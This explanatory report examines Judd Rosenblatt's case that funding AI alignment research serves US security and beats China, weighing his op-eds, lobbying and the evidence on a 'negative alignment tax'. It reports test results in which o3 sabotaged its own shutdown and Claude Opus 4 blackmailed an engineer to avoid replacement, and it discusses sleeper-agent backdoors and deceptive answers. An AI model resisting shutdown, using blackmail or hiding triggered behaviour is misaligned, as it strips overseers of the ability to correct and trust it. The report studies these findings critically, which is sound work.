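# Judd Rosenblatt's case for AI alignment as US national security and competitive advantage

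## Rosenblatt's argument that solving alignment is how America wins

Judd Rosenblatt is the founder and chief executive of AE Studio, a consulting business that builds software and AI products for clients. He started it without outside investors, and it puts its profits into research on keeping AI under human control. He told City Journal (2025), the magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute, that the consultancy grew to more than 160 people and that he turned to this research after having children and seeing how few people worked on the problem. Since late 2024 he has argued in op-eds, on a policy podcast and in meetings with Republican lawmakers that the US government should fund such research on a large scale. He believes that AI people can control is also more capable, and that funding this research is therefore how the United States beats China.

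Alignment is the research problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers publish, defines the tax as the extra money, developer time and computing power that an aligned system requires, and the performance it loses, relative to an unaligned one. In the best case it describes, the tax is zero, and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. Rosenblatt's case rests on a negative alignment tax, which is what he and his colleagues call it when an alignment technique makes a system more capable. In *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), AE Studio granted that alignment researchers had historically predicted a significant tax, but argued that this prediction looked increasingly unlikely.

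Two more terms recur. Race framing is the practice of presenting AI policy as a contest with China that the United States must win. Neglected approaches are unconventional directions in alignment research that get little funding. One that Rosenblatt described in a forum comment is to engineer an AI agent whose goals include other agents' interests. He suspects this could have a negative alignment tax, since many social skills may need the same foundation. AE Studio, where Rosenblatt is chief executive, pursues neglected approaches and wants government to fund them, so it stands to gain from the policy he recommends.

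Drawn together from his various pieces, and put as strongly as they allow, the argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can yet keep advanced AI reliably under human control.
2. An AI that nobody controls threatens American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one does.
3. Alignment research makes AI more useful and more capable.
4. China already treats control over AI as a strategic asset.
5. Companies underfund the alignment research that national security needs.

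Rosenblatt therefore concludes that the US government should fund alignment research. His claims about control and sovereignty would justify some spending even if alignment slowed American AI down. If alignment also makes AI more capable, as he claims, that spending would help America win the AI race.

### Control and sovereignty

Rosenblatt's basic reason for thinking that advanced AI is out of reliable control is that its developers cannot see how it works. A model that appears to pursue the goal its developers set, he told City Journal, might be doing so only until it is powerful enough to do something else, and nobody can look inside to check. If that is right, good behavior in testing is weak evidence of good behavior later. Rosenblatt and Berg (2025), in *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, add the problem of sleeper agents, which are harmful behaviors that lie dormant in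 a model until a particular trigger sets them off. (Cameron Berg is a research director at AE Studio.)

He supported the claim with test results in *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control*, a Wall Street Journal op-ed published June 1, 2025. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, had found that OpenAI's model o3 prevented its own shutdown in 79 of 100 trials, and in 7 percent of trials even when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown. Rosenblatt also cited a test by the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid being replaced 84 percent of the time.

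The figures are accurate, but they depend on the test conditions. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* describes Palisade's test. Each model worked through basic math problems, and after the third a warning appeared that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, o3 sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs. Two other OpenAI models, codex-mini and o4-mini, did so in 12 runs and 1 run, respectively, while models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied every time. The figure of 79 comes from the runs without that instruction. The smaller number seems to us the better evidence for Rosenblatt's premise, because a model that blocks a shutdown it was told to allow has disobeyed, while one given no such instruction may just be continuing its assigned task.

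Anthropic published the blackmail result in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report released with the model. Researchers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The 84 percent applies to a version in which the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values; the rate was higher when the emails implied that it did not share them. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The company concluded that its findings did not amount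 to a major new risk.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that by late 2026 every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored zero on the blackmail test. But Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, with minimal impact. This evidence supports the word "reliably" in Rosenblatt's premise, but it does not establish that current models are escaping human control in any general sense.

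*Making a conservative case for alignment*, which Rosenblatt and his colleagues posted on LessWrong in November 2024, extends the argument from control to sovereignty. It claims that an unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would endanger American sovereignty as much as an AGI built in China would. The post asserts this more than it argues for it, but the reasoning is easy to supply. Americans have reason to fear a Chinese AGI because somebody else would decide their country's future, and an AGI that its American builders can't control would also take that decision out of American hands. Building such an AGI first would then mean, in the post's words, "merely winning a preliminary sprint toward an uncontrollable technology."

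This treats the two losses as equally bad but leaves open how likely each one is. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead is probable and a loss of control is remote can accept that and still put all the money into speed. The argument therefore requires a substantial chance that much more powerful successors to today's models would escape control altogether, not just evidence that models sometimes disobey in tests. To support this, Rosenblatt relies on the pace of progress. He told City Journal that the consensus was that AI would become between 10,000 and a million times more powerful within five years, though he did not say how that power would be measured.

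### Why control should make AI more capable

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. A language model trained only to predict text will continue a prompt in some plausible way, which may not be what the user wanted. RLHF shifts it toward the answers people prefer. Alignment researchers worked on the method to make models follow human wishes, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, released in 2022. In Rosenblatt's account, alignment research turned a technology that was hard to use into a product that started the AI boom.

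When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Rosenblatt told City Journal that it strongly reinforced the idea of a negative alignment tax. He said DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to make the model reason step by step, which improved both its performance and the transparency of its reasoning. This uses "alignment" to mean more than making a system do what people intend. By December 2025, Rosenblatt and Berg were illustrating the general point with the F-16 fighter, whose success they attributed to its strict design constraints.

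If the alignment tax really is negative, developers have a commercial reason to align their systems, aligned systems outcompete unaligned ones, and nobody has to slow down. Rosenblatt can also oppose heavy regulation on safety grounds, as he did on the podcast, by arguing that it would hold back the advances that make AI both more aligned and more capable.

Rosenblatt also has a political reason to want the claim to be true. In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, he and his colleagues judged that the incoming Republican government would not tolerate alignment methods that made AI noticeably less capable, because the pull toward more capable systems would be too strong. They still considered alignment necessary, so they thought it best to look for methods that improve both alignment and capability. This is a sensible way to choose research projects under a political constraint, but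 it is not evidence that the methods are there to be found. He and his colleagues acknowledge that many of the post's ideas are "significantly more plausible" if such methods exist.

The RLHF example is also not enough to establish Rosenblatt's conclusion. RLHF is one alignment technique that made AI far more useful, but Rosenblatt wants government to fund techniques that nobody has yet developed. One past success is little evidence of how many of those will make AI more capable.

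### What China wants and what companies will pay for

Rosenblatt and Berg contend that China is working systematically to control AI while American defense procurement treats alignment as an afterthought. They cite an $8.2 billion national AI investment fund that Beijing launched in January 2025, the emphasis in Chinese policy since 2017 on AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable," and Chinese military strategists who stress keeping systems under operational command. They say Beijing understands that alignment research speeds up capabilities, though it is open to dispute whether the fund and the policy language support that reading. The claim about China makes their argument urgent, because if alignment confers an advantage and a rival is already pursuing it, the United States can lose by waiting.

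Rosenblatt and Berg argue for public money because AI companies optimize for commercial performance and so leave critical security problems unsolved. These problems include keeping a system's objectives stable over long operations, building shutdown procedures it cannot circumvent, making long chains of decisions interpretable, and resisting manipulation by an adversary. Few commercial customers ask for solutions, but a military needs them before it can trust an AI system with anything important. Rosenblatt and Berg compare the work to cryptography and semiconductor security, which the government funded because market incentives did not match defense needs.

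This is hard to reconcile with the claim that alignment is profitable. In February 2025 Rosenblatt told City Journal that the more a company invests in alignment, the more likely it is to win in the market. He also said he would ideally have government encourage private investment, because he generally dislikes government involvement. If alignment is that profitable, it is not obvious why companies need encouragement, let alone taxpayer funding.

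Rosenblatt has a partial answer. He said on the podcast that research is risky and nobody knows in advance which direction will work, but that the ambitious projects that succeed yield orders of magnitude more economic value than the cautious ones. A company that has to show results soon may pass up a risky project that would be worthwhile for the country as a whole. One could add that a company gains little lead from an invention that all its rivals use, and Rosenblatt and Berg observe that most major labs have adopted techniques designed to make AI more aligned. This is a standard economic case for public research funding, but it gives less support to the claim about beating China, because ideas also cross borders. On Rosenblatt's own account, DeepSeek built on open-source work and on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

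Anthropic's experience with blackmail offers evidence both for and against the premise that alignment research is underfunded. The company found the behavior in its models, traced it largely to safety training that had not kept up with the use of models as agents, and changed the training. In one experiment, training on examples of the model declining to misbehave cut the rate of misaligned behavior from 22 to 15 percent, while examples that also included its reasoning about values and ethics cut it to 3 percent. So at least one company pays for alignment research when a failure shows up in its own models. But Anthropic calls the full alignment of highly intelligent AI an unsolved problem, and says that its auditing cannot yet rule out scenarios in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic autonomous action. A defense ministry would want to buy assurance against such scenarios, and the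 premise about underfunding is most convincing for the research needed to provide it.

### How the emphasis moved from 2024 to 2026

Rosenblatt and his colleagues wrote their November 2024 LessWrong post for alignment researchers, few of whom are conservatives, to explain how they had been pitching alignment to Republicans. The post openly discusses human extinction. They present avoiding an AI catastrophe as conservative in the most basic sense, since it preserves what earlier generations built, and they invoke Herman Kahn, the RAND Corporation strategist who made Americans think through nuclear war. They describe China as a rival whose leader might share their fear of catastrophe. They report that some observers call Xi Jinping a "doomer," someone who expects AI to end in disaster, but they advise some skepticism about such signals from Beijing.

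Much of this argument also appears in *How Trump can make AI safe*, Rosenblatt's op-ed for the syndication service InsideSources, which the Las Vegas Review-Journal also ran. It probably dates from early 2025, since Rosenblatt calls Joe Biden a former president and treats Donald Trump's return to office as new. The sentence about sovereignty reappears there nearly word for word. The main proposal is a Manhattan Project for alignment, but Rosenblatt also wanted Trump to use his deal-making skills to create a framework for responsible AI development, and he warned against moves that would force China to see AI as a zero-sum race. At that point he thought China was behind because it had not made the investments in computing that it would need to compete. On the podcast that February, he took a harder tone. He described the two countries as effectively at war and hoped that Trump could use Xi's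 own fears to "bully" him into slowing down or following the American lead.

The June 2025 op-ed focused on the models' own behavior and opened with the shutdown and blackmail results. The piece Rosenblatt wrote with Berg, which The Wall Street Journal (2025) published on December 1, emphasizes a different danger again. Rosenblatt and Berg worry mainly that the Pentagon, which was negotiating AI contracts worth up to $200 million each, would buy systems that an adversary could compromise. They cite Chinese intrusions into American telecommunications and infrastructure, and the indictment of a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets (he had pleaded not guilty). They do not mention human extinction or a deal with Xi. They also define alignment in more military terms, describing systems that stay faithful to their "intended mission" under "adversarial pressures."

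This may reflect a change of audience more than a change of mind, since a system that keeps to its purpose under attack is also, in part, one its makers can control. But security against attack doesn't guarantee control. A military could have an AI that is secure against Chinese tampering and follows orders well in every tested situation, and still not know what the AI would do once it was far more capable than its supervisors.

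Over the same period, Rosenblatt became more confident that alignment improves capability. In November 2024 he called the link between alignment and competitiveness "plausible" and qualified it with an "if." In the Las Vegas Review-Journal he wrote that the evidence "increasingly suggests" it. By December 2025 he presented it as a fact that Beijing had grasped and many American policymakers had missed. The Wall Street Journal published another op-ed by him, "How to Beat China and Make AI Safe," in July 2026. On its *Media & writing* page, AE Studio summarizes the op-ed as an argument that alignment improves capability while cordoning off dangerous knowledge, and ends the summary with "Winning the AI race and making AI safe are the same problem." The mention of dangerous knowledge probably refers to the company's work with Anthropic on confining such knowledge to parts of a model that developers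 can switch off.

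## His outreach to Republicans and what he asks of government

In spring 2024 AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports about 125 responses from researchers and 250 from effective altruists, nearly all of whom answered posts on two web forums. Only six respondents, four of them researchers, called themselves conservatives. Rosenblatt and his colleagues later explained their interest in Republicans by citing the finding that more than 98 percent of respondents did not identify as conservative. For the researchers alone the figure is about 97 percent. People who answer forum posts may not represent either group, but the sample would have to be very unusual for the survey to have missed a large number of conservatives.

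Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, warned that this shortage could cause the kind of problems it has caused in academia, especially as safety researchers moved into policy advocacy. Rosenblatt and his colleagues started pitching Republican lawmakers some months before the 2024 election, in case Donald Trump won. After he did, they argued in *Making a conservative case for alignment* that anyone serious about alignment had to plan for the possibility that he would be president when AGI arrived.

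They also saw some reasons for optimism. Trump had called "super duper AI" frightening. His daughter Ivanka had recommended *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay on the approach of AGI. Elon Musk had worried about AI for years. They also thought, following the policy writer Dean Ball, that Republicans were less likely than Democrats to add unrelated social goals to an AI bill. But they conceded that the people around Trump were "extremely high-variance characters."

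Rosenblatt was telling Republicans that alignment requires no slowing of AI development at all, but on that question he does not represent the field he wants government to fund. Roughly two-thirds of the alignment researchers in the survey supported pausing or slowing development.

### The meetings, by his own account

Rosenblatt and his colleagues say they met members of the House task force on AI, senior congressional staff and think tank researchers. They held back their proposals and first explained that nobody understands what happens inside an AI model, and that models have improved predictably as developers used more data and computing power. These explanations, they say, consistently led to "oh shit, this seems like a big deal" moments. They then described weak security at the leading AI companies and Chinese theft of intellectual property, which made the problem feel urgent.

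Rosenblatt and his colleagues say policymakers needed time to absorb this, then began to suggest remedies themselves, such as more money for the government's AI Safety Institute or Pentagon planning for AGI. When lawmakers asked how anyone would solve alignment, the group proposed a large research program.

Herman Kahn's phrase "thinking the unthinkable" helped Rosenblatt and his colleagues raise ideas that might otherwise have sounded like science fiction. Rosenblatt used it the same way on the City Journal podcast, saying the country needed someone like Kahn to think realistically about losing control of AI, and even about diplomacy with it. He and his colleagues advised others to build relationships with conservatives on values they really share and not to fake allegiance. They wanted more genuine conservatives to explain the subject in Washington, rather than people "kinda pretending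 to be" conservative. When a commenter pointed out that their post never mentioned Christianity, they answered that they were trying to persuade policymakers in Washington, who are not typical conservatives.

This account comes entirely from Rosenblatt and his colleagues, who do not name the lawmakers or say how many they met. No lawmaker appears to have described the meetings publicly. The reported reactions are plausible, but people who agree to a meeting about AI risk are probably more curious than most, and expressing alarm in private does not commit them to a vote. Rosenblatt was more restrained on the podcast. He said many Republicans in Congress were extremely worried about existential risk and wanted to legislate, but did not know what to do. He expected them to wait for the Trump administration to propose something and then support it.

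Independent evidence suggests that some Republicans share the worry. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable that April. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction." Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, doubted that AI would kill anyone in the room but urged the federal government to "seriously fund AI safety research." Rosenblatt does not appear in the story, and the lawmakers had other reasons for concern. Many were uneasy about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers because of its hacking ability.

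### One essay in two versions

Rosenblatt's approach to different audiences is easiest to see in an essay from February 2025, which exists in two versions. LessWrong carried *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*. On AE Studio's site the essay is by Rosenblatt (2025), in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*. Most of the text is the same, including ten research papers offered as evidence that alignment improves performance and three policy proposals. The main differences are these:

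| | LessWrong | AE Studio's site |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Solar and wind power | The F-16 fighter |
| Example of falling costs | Solar power, from $100 per watt in the 1970s to under $0.30 | Precision guidance, from million-dollar prototypes to affordable parts |
| Model for government incentives | Guaranteed prices for solar power | Defense purchasing that rewards cybersecurity |
| Whom to treat as equal partners | "right-leaning policymakers" | "us conservatives" |
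| A global pause in AI development | Could eventually become plausible | No such remark |
| Whether the cited methods could align superintelligent AI | "highly unlikely" to be sufficient | No such remark |

Choosing examples that an audience will like is ordinary persuasion, and the policy proposals do not change. The missing caveats are more of a problem. In a footnote on LessWrong, the authors add that improving current capabilities can create new alignment problems, because it gives models more ways to get around human oversight. A congressional aide who read only the military version would not learn this, or that the authors doubt these methods would work on the systems that worry them most.

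A commenter on the earlier conservative-case post had already objected to this sort of omission. The commenter thought serious regulation and a slowdown would probably be necessary, and wanted a strategy in which policymakers hear "hard truths" at some point. Rosenblatt and his colleagues had assumed that Republicans would not accept a significant alignment tax. The commenter offered odds of at least ten to one that Republicans would accept such a tax before research eliminated it for dangerously capable systems, reasoning that Republicans are "more flexible than reality."

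Rosenblatt compares alignment to the F-16. In the 1960s and 1970s, a group of American officers and analysts nicknamed the Fighter Mafia argued for a small, light fighter when the Air Force favored large, heavily armed ones. They relied on energy-maneuverability theory, which rates an aircraft by how quickly it can gain height or speed. At a given moment, that rate is thrust minus drag, multiplied by speed and divided by weight, so a lighter plane with the same engine and drag does better. As Rosenblatt tells it, military leaders dismissed the idea as naive, but the F-16 outperformed heavier rivals, and air forces around the world bought it for its performance, whatever they thought of the theory. He says AI companies likewise use RLHF because competition requires it, not necessarily because they care about alignment.

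The comparison is weaker than it looks. The Fighter Mafia wanted a light plane because they expected lightness to win air battles. Alignment researchers are trying to keep AI under control, and whether their methods also make it more capable is a separate question. The Air Force also relaxed the constraint, adding radar and ground-attack equipment that made the F-16 heavier than its original advocates wanted. The F-16's history supports only the uncontroversial claim that a design limit can help.

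Solar power is a better comparison for someone asking for public money, because it was expensive for decades and government support helped bring the price down. But the comparison also implies that alignment may have a downside at first, which is a weaker claim than saying alignment already makes AI better.

### The requests

Rosenblatt has made six main requests of the federal government:

- A research program on the scale of the Manhattan Project, run jointly by government and private organizations and devoted to basic research and neglected approaches. This was the main request in *Making a conservative case for alignment*.
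- Money from DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research. Rosenblatt told City Journal that it could eventually put "hundreds of millions or billions" of dollars directly into alignment.
- A share of the computing power at data centers on federal land. The February 2025 essay extends this to other computing infrastructure that the federal government funds, and would reserve the share for "capability-friendly" alignment research.
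- Rewards for companies that adopt the best alignment methods or openly test new ones, with no penalty for those that do not. The essay suggests computing credits, grants and preference in government contracts.
- Rapid expansion of the use of AI agents to do alignment research, as soon as they can contribute. The essay argues that this would be worthwhile even if only about 1 percent of their output were of any use.
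- Alignment terms in major Pentagon AI contracts. Rosenblatt and Berg would require contractors to devote computing resources to the security problems they say companies neglect, including verified shutdown procedures and the elimination of sleeper agents.

In the same December 2025 op-ed, Rosenblatt and Berg asked for direct federal funding of neglected research and for special AI research zones on federal land, with alignment requirements from the start. On the podcast, Rosenblatt also favored strict export controls on chips and better protection of AI companies against espionage. He opposed a Texas bill against algorithmic discrimination, which he thought would impose requirements no AI developer could meet.

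The contract terms and the computing share are mandates, but they would bind only companies that want federal money, land or business, so Rosenblatt can ask for them while opposing general regulation. He has not said what percentage of computing power he wants, and the DARPA range is too wide to serve as a budget.

It is also unclear how an official would tell alignment research from ordinary product development. Jordan McGillis, who interviewed Rosenblatt for City Journal, asked how a company could credibly show the government that it was working on alignment. Rosenblatt called it a great question that needed further thought. A LessWrong commenter on *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* raised the same problem, suggesting that companies could relabel capability work as safety work to collect subsidies. Rosenblatt's thesis makes this harder to prevent, because he predicts that good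 alignment research will itself improve a product's performance. Some readers also fear that a Manhattan Project for alignment would end up advancing AI capabilities. The requirements in the Pentagon proposal are his most promising answer so far, because an official could at least ask for a shutdown test and see the result.

Rosenblatt and his colleagues acknowledged AE Studio's own stake in these policies in a footnote to *Making a conservative case for alignment*. They wrote that they were at first reluctant to promote neglected approaches in Washington, because "it happens to be exactly what we are doing at AE Studio." Others advised them to be more direct, and they were glad they had been, since the idea appealed to conservatives, particularly when tied to economic competitiveness. AE Studio now lists grants among its sources of research funding and says it collaborates with DARPA, including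 on a program about sleeper agents. The op-ed identifies both authors as AE Studio employees but does not disclose that the company does the kind of research they want government to fund.

The survey makes this interest matter somewhat more. Its respondents generally thought current research was not on track to solve alignment and did not cover the range of plausible approaches, which supports Rosenblatt's call for new directions. But they were least enthusiastic about theoretical work, the category that AE Studio said would probably include its own neglected approaches. The company replied that popular research areas may simply offer quicker and more prestigious results. That may be true, but a government program would do better to let independent reviewers choose among neglected approaches than to rely on the organizations that propose them.

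### Whose values, and whose party

A self-described moderate who had been voting for conservatives and was very skeptical of AI catastrophe left a long comment on the conservative-case post. The commenter agreed that alignment makes a system more useful, but objected that public discussion seemed to be about aligning AI with the "very leftist companies that make it" when it should have been about aligning it with the user. The commenter saw no reason for a conservative to support research that turns AI against conservatives.

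Rosenblatt and his co-authors on the post agreed with the commenter and called the comment a good summary of the main obstacles for anyone dealing with lawmakers, but they did not say whose wishes an aligned system should follow when users, developers and governments disagree. Rosenblatt's later writing suggests the government's, at least in military use. He and Berg want systems that are "reliably steerable toward American strategic objectives." Some Republicans would welcome that. At the April 2026 roundtable, John McGuire of Virginia worried that an AI system might block lethal military action based on its own moral conclusions. But making a system obey the Pentagon does not address the concerns of a voter who distrusts the company behind a chatbot.

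Another commenter thought the approach was a mistake because any mention of party or ideology risks making AI safety a partisan cause, as happened with masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. The commenter said this damage is almost impossible to undo and that advocates should make apolitical arguments to whoever holds power. The authors replied that polarization had already begun. In their view, people on the left had been attaching progressive social goals to AI safety, and people on the right were coming to see it as "woke BS." They explained why conservatives should care about AI safety because hardly anyone else had.

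This is a good reason to write for conservatives, and someone has to if nearly everyone in the field is on the other side. But it doesn't justify criticizing Democrats. The post dismissed Kamala Harris's comments on AI risk as "DEI-flavored," referring to diversity, equity and inclusion programs, and blamed the left for confusing extinction with bias. Such remarks may win over a Republican aide, but they also make the issue more partisan.

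Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, has also appealed to conservatives about AI. At the National Conservatism conference in September 2025, he urged his audience to stop AGI from being built. Both men appeal to the wish to preserve what earlier generations made, but Rosenblatt tells conservatives they can have advanced AI and keep control of it, while Miller asks them to give it up. Rosenblatt's argument is much more likely to persuade a party that wants American companies to win, but Miller's advice would be safer if alignment turns out to be too hard to solve in time.

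### What government has done since

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a DARPA-led program on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, which is close to one of Rosenblatt's requests, but it set no budget. The plan also called for data centers on federal land but did not reserve any of their computing power for alignment.

There is no evidence that Rosenblatt influenced the plan, and others also sought this kind of program. Encode AI, an advocacy group, lobbied on provisions of the fiscal 2026 defense bill concerning a DARPA program on AI reliability, according to a disclosure filed with the U.S. Senate.

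In November 2025 the administration announced the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Darío Gil, a former head of research at IBM and a leading figure in the mission, told Axios' *AI+ Government* that the government's posture toward AI should be "much more proactive." Rosenblatt and Berg called the mission an appropriate investment in capability, but wanted comparable spending on alignment.

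The Pentagon then took nearly the opposite position. In its AI strategy of January 2026, published the month after their op-ed, it said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. The department's leaders evidently believed they had to choose between speed and alignment, and they chose speed. They would not face that choice if Rosenblatt were right that alignment speeds up capability.

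Congress has shown more interest in catastrophic risk. In September 2026 Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said he was working with John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks from AI, Semafor reported. Bernie Sanders was preparing a separate bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Cruz described his bill in terms of dangerous uses of AI and did not mention funding for alignment research.

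Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They will then lead the committees that write the defense and spending bills, so new money for DARPA or alignment terms in Pentagon contracts will need their support. Rosenblatt's published advice on persuasion mostly leaves Democrats out. Trump will still have to sign the bills, and his appointees will still run the Pentagon.

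## Does alignment research make AI more capable?

RLHF is Rosenblatt's best evidence that alignment research makes AI more capable. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a paper in 2022 measuring RLHF's effects, and both found large gains and some losses.

### What RLHF gained and what it cost

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI describe how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The method has three steps:

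1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of a new set of prompts, and people rank them. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r*. Developers fit the scores so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).
3. The language model answers more prompts, and training pushes it toward answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model that came out of step 1, since otherwise it could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

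OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, to that GPT-3 model. InstructGPT's extra training used less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

OpenAI also measured an alignment tax. After RLHF, the model did worse than GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and French-to-English translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into step 3 recovered much of the loss, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

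*The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes Anthropic's paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as finding that alignment training improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. The larger models improved on test questions when the prompt had no worked examples, but RLHF made little difference when the prompt included them. This suggests that RLHF mainly made the model's existing abilities easier to use, which was still worth a great deal commercially.

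It is harder to say how much of the gain came from making the model safer. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* pointed out that developers train a model to answer questions and to refuse dangerous ones. Learning to answer makes the model more useful and arguably more dangerous. It becomes safer by learning to refuse, which also makes it slightly less useful. Another commenter thought that telling raters to ignore harmlessness would probably improve capabilities.

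The 2022 papers give these commenters some support. At Anthropic, reward models trained only on judgments of helpfulness did worse than chance at predicting judgments of harmlessness, though large models could learn both together. When OpenAI's researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more of it than GPT-3 did because it was better at following instructions.

Rosenblatt replied to the second commenter by distinguishing techniques that developers can use for either safety or capability from techniques that inherently improve both. He put RLHF in the latter group and added that it accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its untuned version, which involves far more than refusing to swear. He is right about the size of the difference. But a developer who cares only about capability can keep the ratings for helpfulness and drop the ones for safety, so RLHF's commercial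 success is little evidence that the safety part is commercially worthwhile.

### The "more than 70%" claim

In *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control*, Rosenblatt (2025) wrote that an aligned AI does better than an unaligned one on "real-world tasks" over 70 percent of the time, a finding he credited to unnamed researchers. The figure probably comes from the InstructGPT paper, in which contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 71 percent of the time, even though OpenAI had given GPT-3 a prompt with examples showing it how to follow instructions.

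If that is the source, the sentence overstates the finding. The contractors compared written answers to prompts, mostly from OpenAI's customers, and "better" meant that they preferred one answer to the other. The "unaligned system" was a raw text predictor from 2020, which no company would now sell as an assistant. A comparison with a model trained only to be helpful would have been more useful to lawmakers.

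The op-ed's next examples have a similar problem. Rosenblatt mentions reports that Ernie, a Baidu model built to reflect the Chinese government's "core socialist values," outperformed ChatGPT on some tasks in Chinese. But a Chinese company has many advantages in Chinese, such as its training data, and he gives no reason to credit the political rules for the result. He also says that later alignment methods, including direct preference optimization, have made AI "faster, smarter and cheaper." Direct preference optimization trains a model directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. Alignment training then takes less computation, which lowers the alignment tax but does not by itself make the finished model smarter.

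### Alignment or ordinary accuracy

More recent evidence comes from the ten papers Rosenblatt listed in his February 2025 essay. According to his summaries, four report gains only in mathematics, commonsense reasoning or planning.

*Critique Fine-Tuning*, one of these papers, trained models to criticize incorrect solutions to problems instead of imitating correct ones. With about 50,000 examples and an hour of training, the models matched others trained on far more data. This looks like a good way to teach mathematics. Rosenblatt counts it as alignment because critical feedback is an "alignment-focused objective," but learning to spot algebra mistakes does not make a model more likely to accept being shut down. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* is an even weaker example. It has a model generate several candidate plans, recombine them and refine the results. Rosenblatt calls this "aligning the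 inference process itself," but by that standard almost any improvement in reasoning would count as alignment.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* is about alignment in the relevant sense, but it reports that RLHF makes models forget things they could do before. It compares ways to prevent this and finds that averaging the model's parameters from before and after the training works best. Rosenblatt writes that this gives the alignment gains "with minimal loss of pre-trained knowledge," which is still a small loss.

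The best example we looked at is *Aligner*, in which a small add-on model corrects a larger model's answers. The corrections make the answers more helpful, more honest and less harmful, so safety and usefulness improve together. But the operator has to run the second model on every answer, which takes extra computing power.

The earlier *The case for a negative alignment tax* had relied on OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. AE Studio called it the strongest evidence to date that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both capability and safety. It cited a fourfold improvement on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A commenter replied that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation that it had trained o1 this way.

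Rosenblatt could answer that accuracy is part of alignment, because a wrong solution isn't what the user wanted. He comes close to saying this in a footnote, where he calls models that reliably do what people want "simply better products." But then his thesis is true almost by definition, and it covers work that companies already have good reason to fund. A commenter on the 2024 post described what a real alignment tax would look like. An untuned model sometimes writes professional code with a subtle, deliberate backdoor, while the aligned version reliably writes novice-looking code with none. As Rosenblatt summarizes them, none of the ten papers makes such a comparison.

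### AE Studio's own methods

AE Studio's neglected approaches are a fairer test because they are the kind of research Rosenblatt wants government to fund. One of them, self-other overlap, trains a model to have similar internal activity when it processes a statement about someone else and the same statement about itself. The idea is that a model has to represent itself and others differently in order to deceive.

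AE Studio's researchers tested this in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), using a scenario in which a would-be burglar asks the model where to find a valuable object. Misleading answers fell from 74 to 17 percent in a small model, with no observed loss of general ability. In two larger models they fell from 100 percent to 9 and 3 percent, with a small effect on capabilities. The results are encouraging for honesty in one narrow setting, where the honest answer helps the burglar, and they show almost no loss of capability.

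GRAM is AE Studio's work with Anthropic on confining dangerous knowledge to removable modules. It appears to build on gradient routing, a technique Rosenblatt discussed on a podcast in June 2026. In ordinary training, any text can change any of a model's parameters, so what the model learns about making pathogens ends up spread throughout it. With gradient routing, developers label the dangerous texts and let those texts change only a designated set of parameters, which they can remove before releasing the model.

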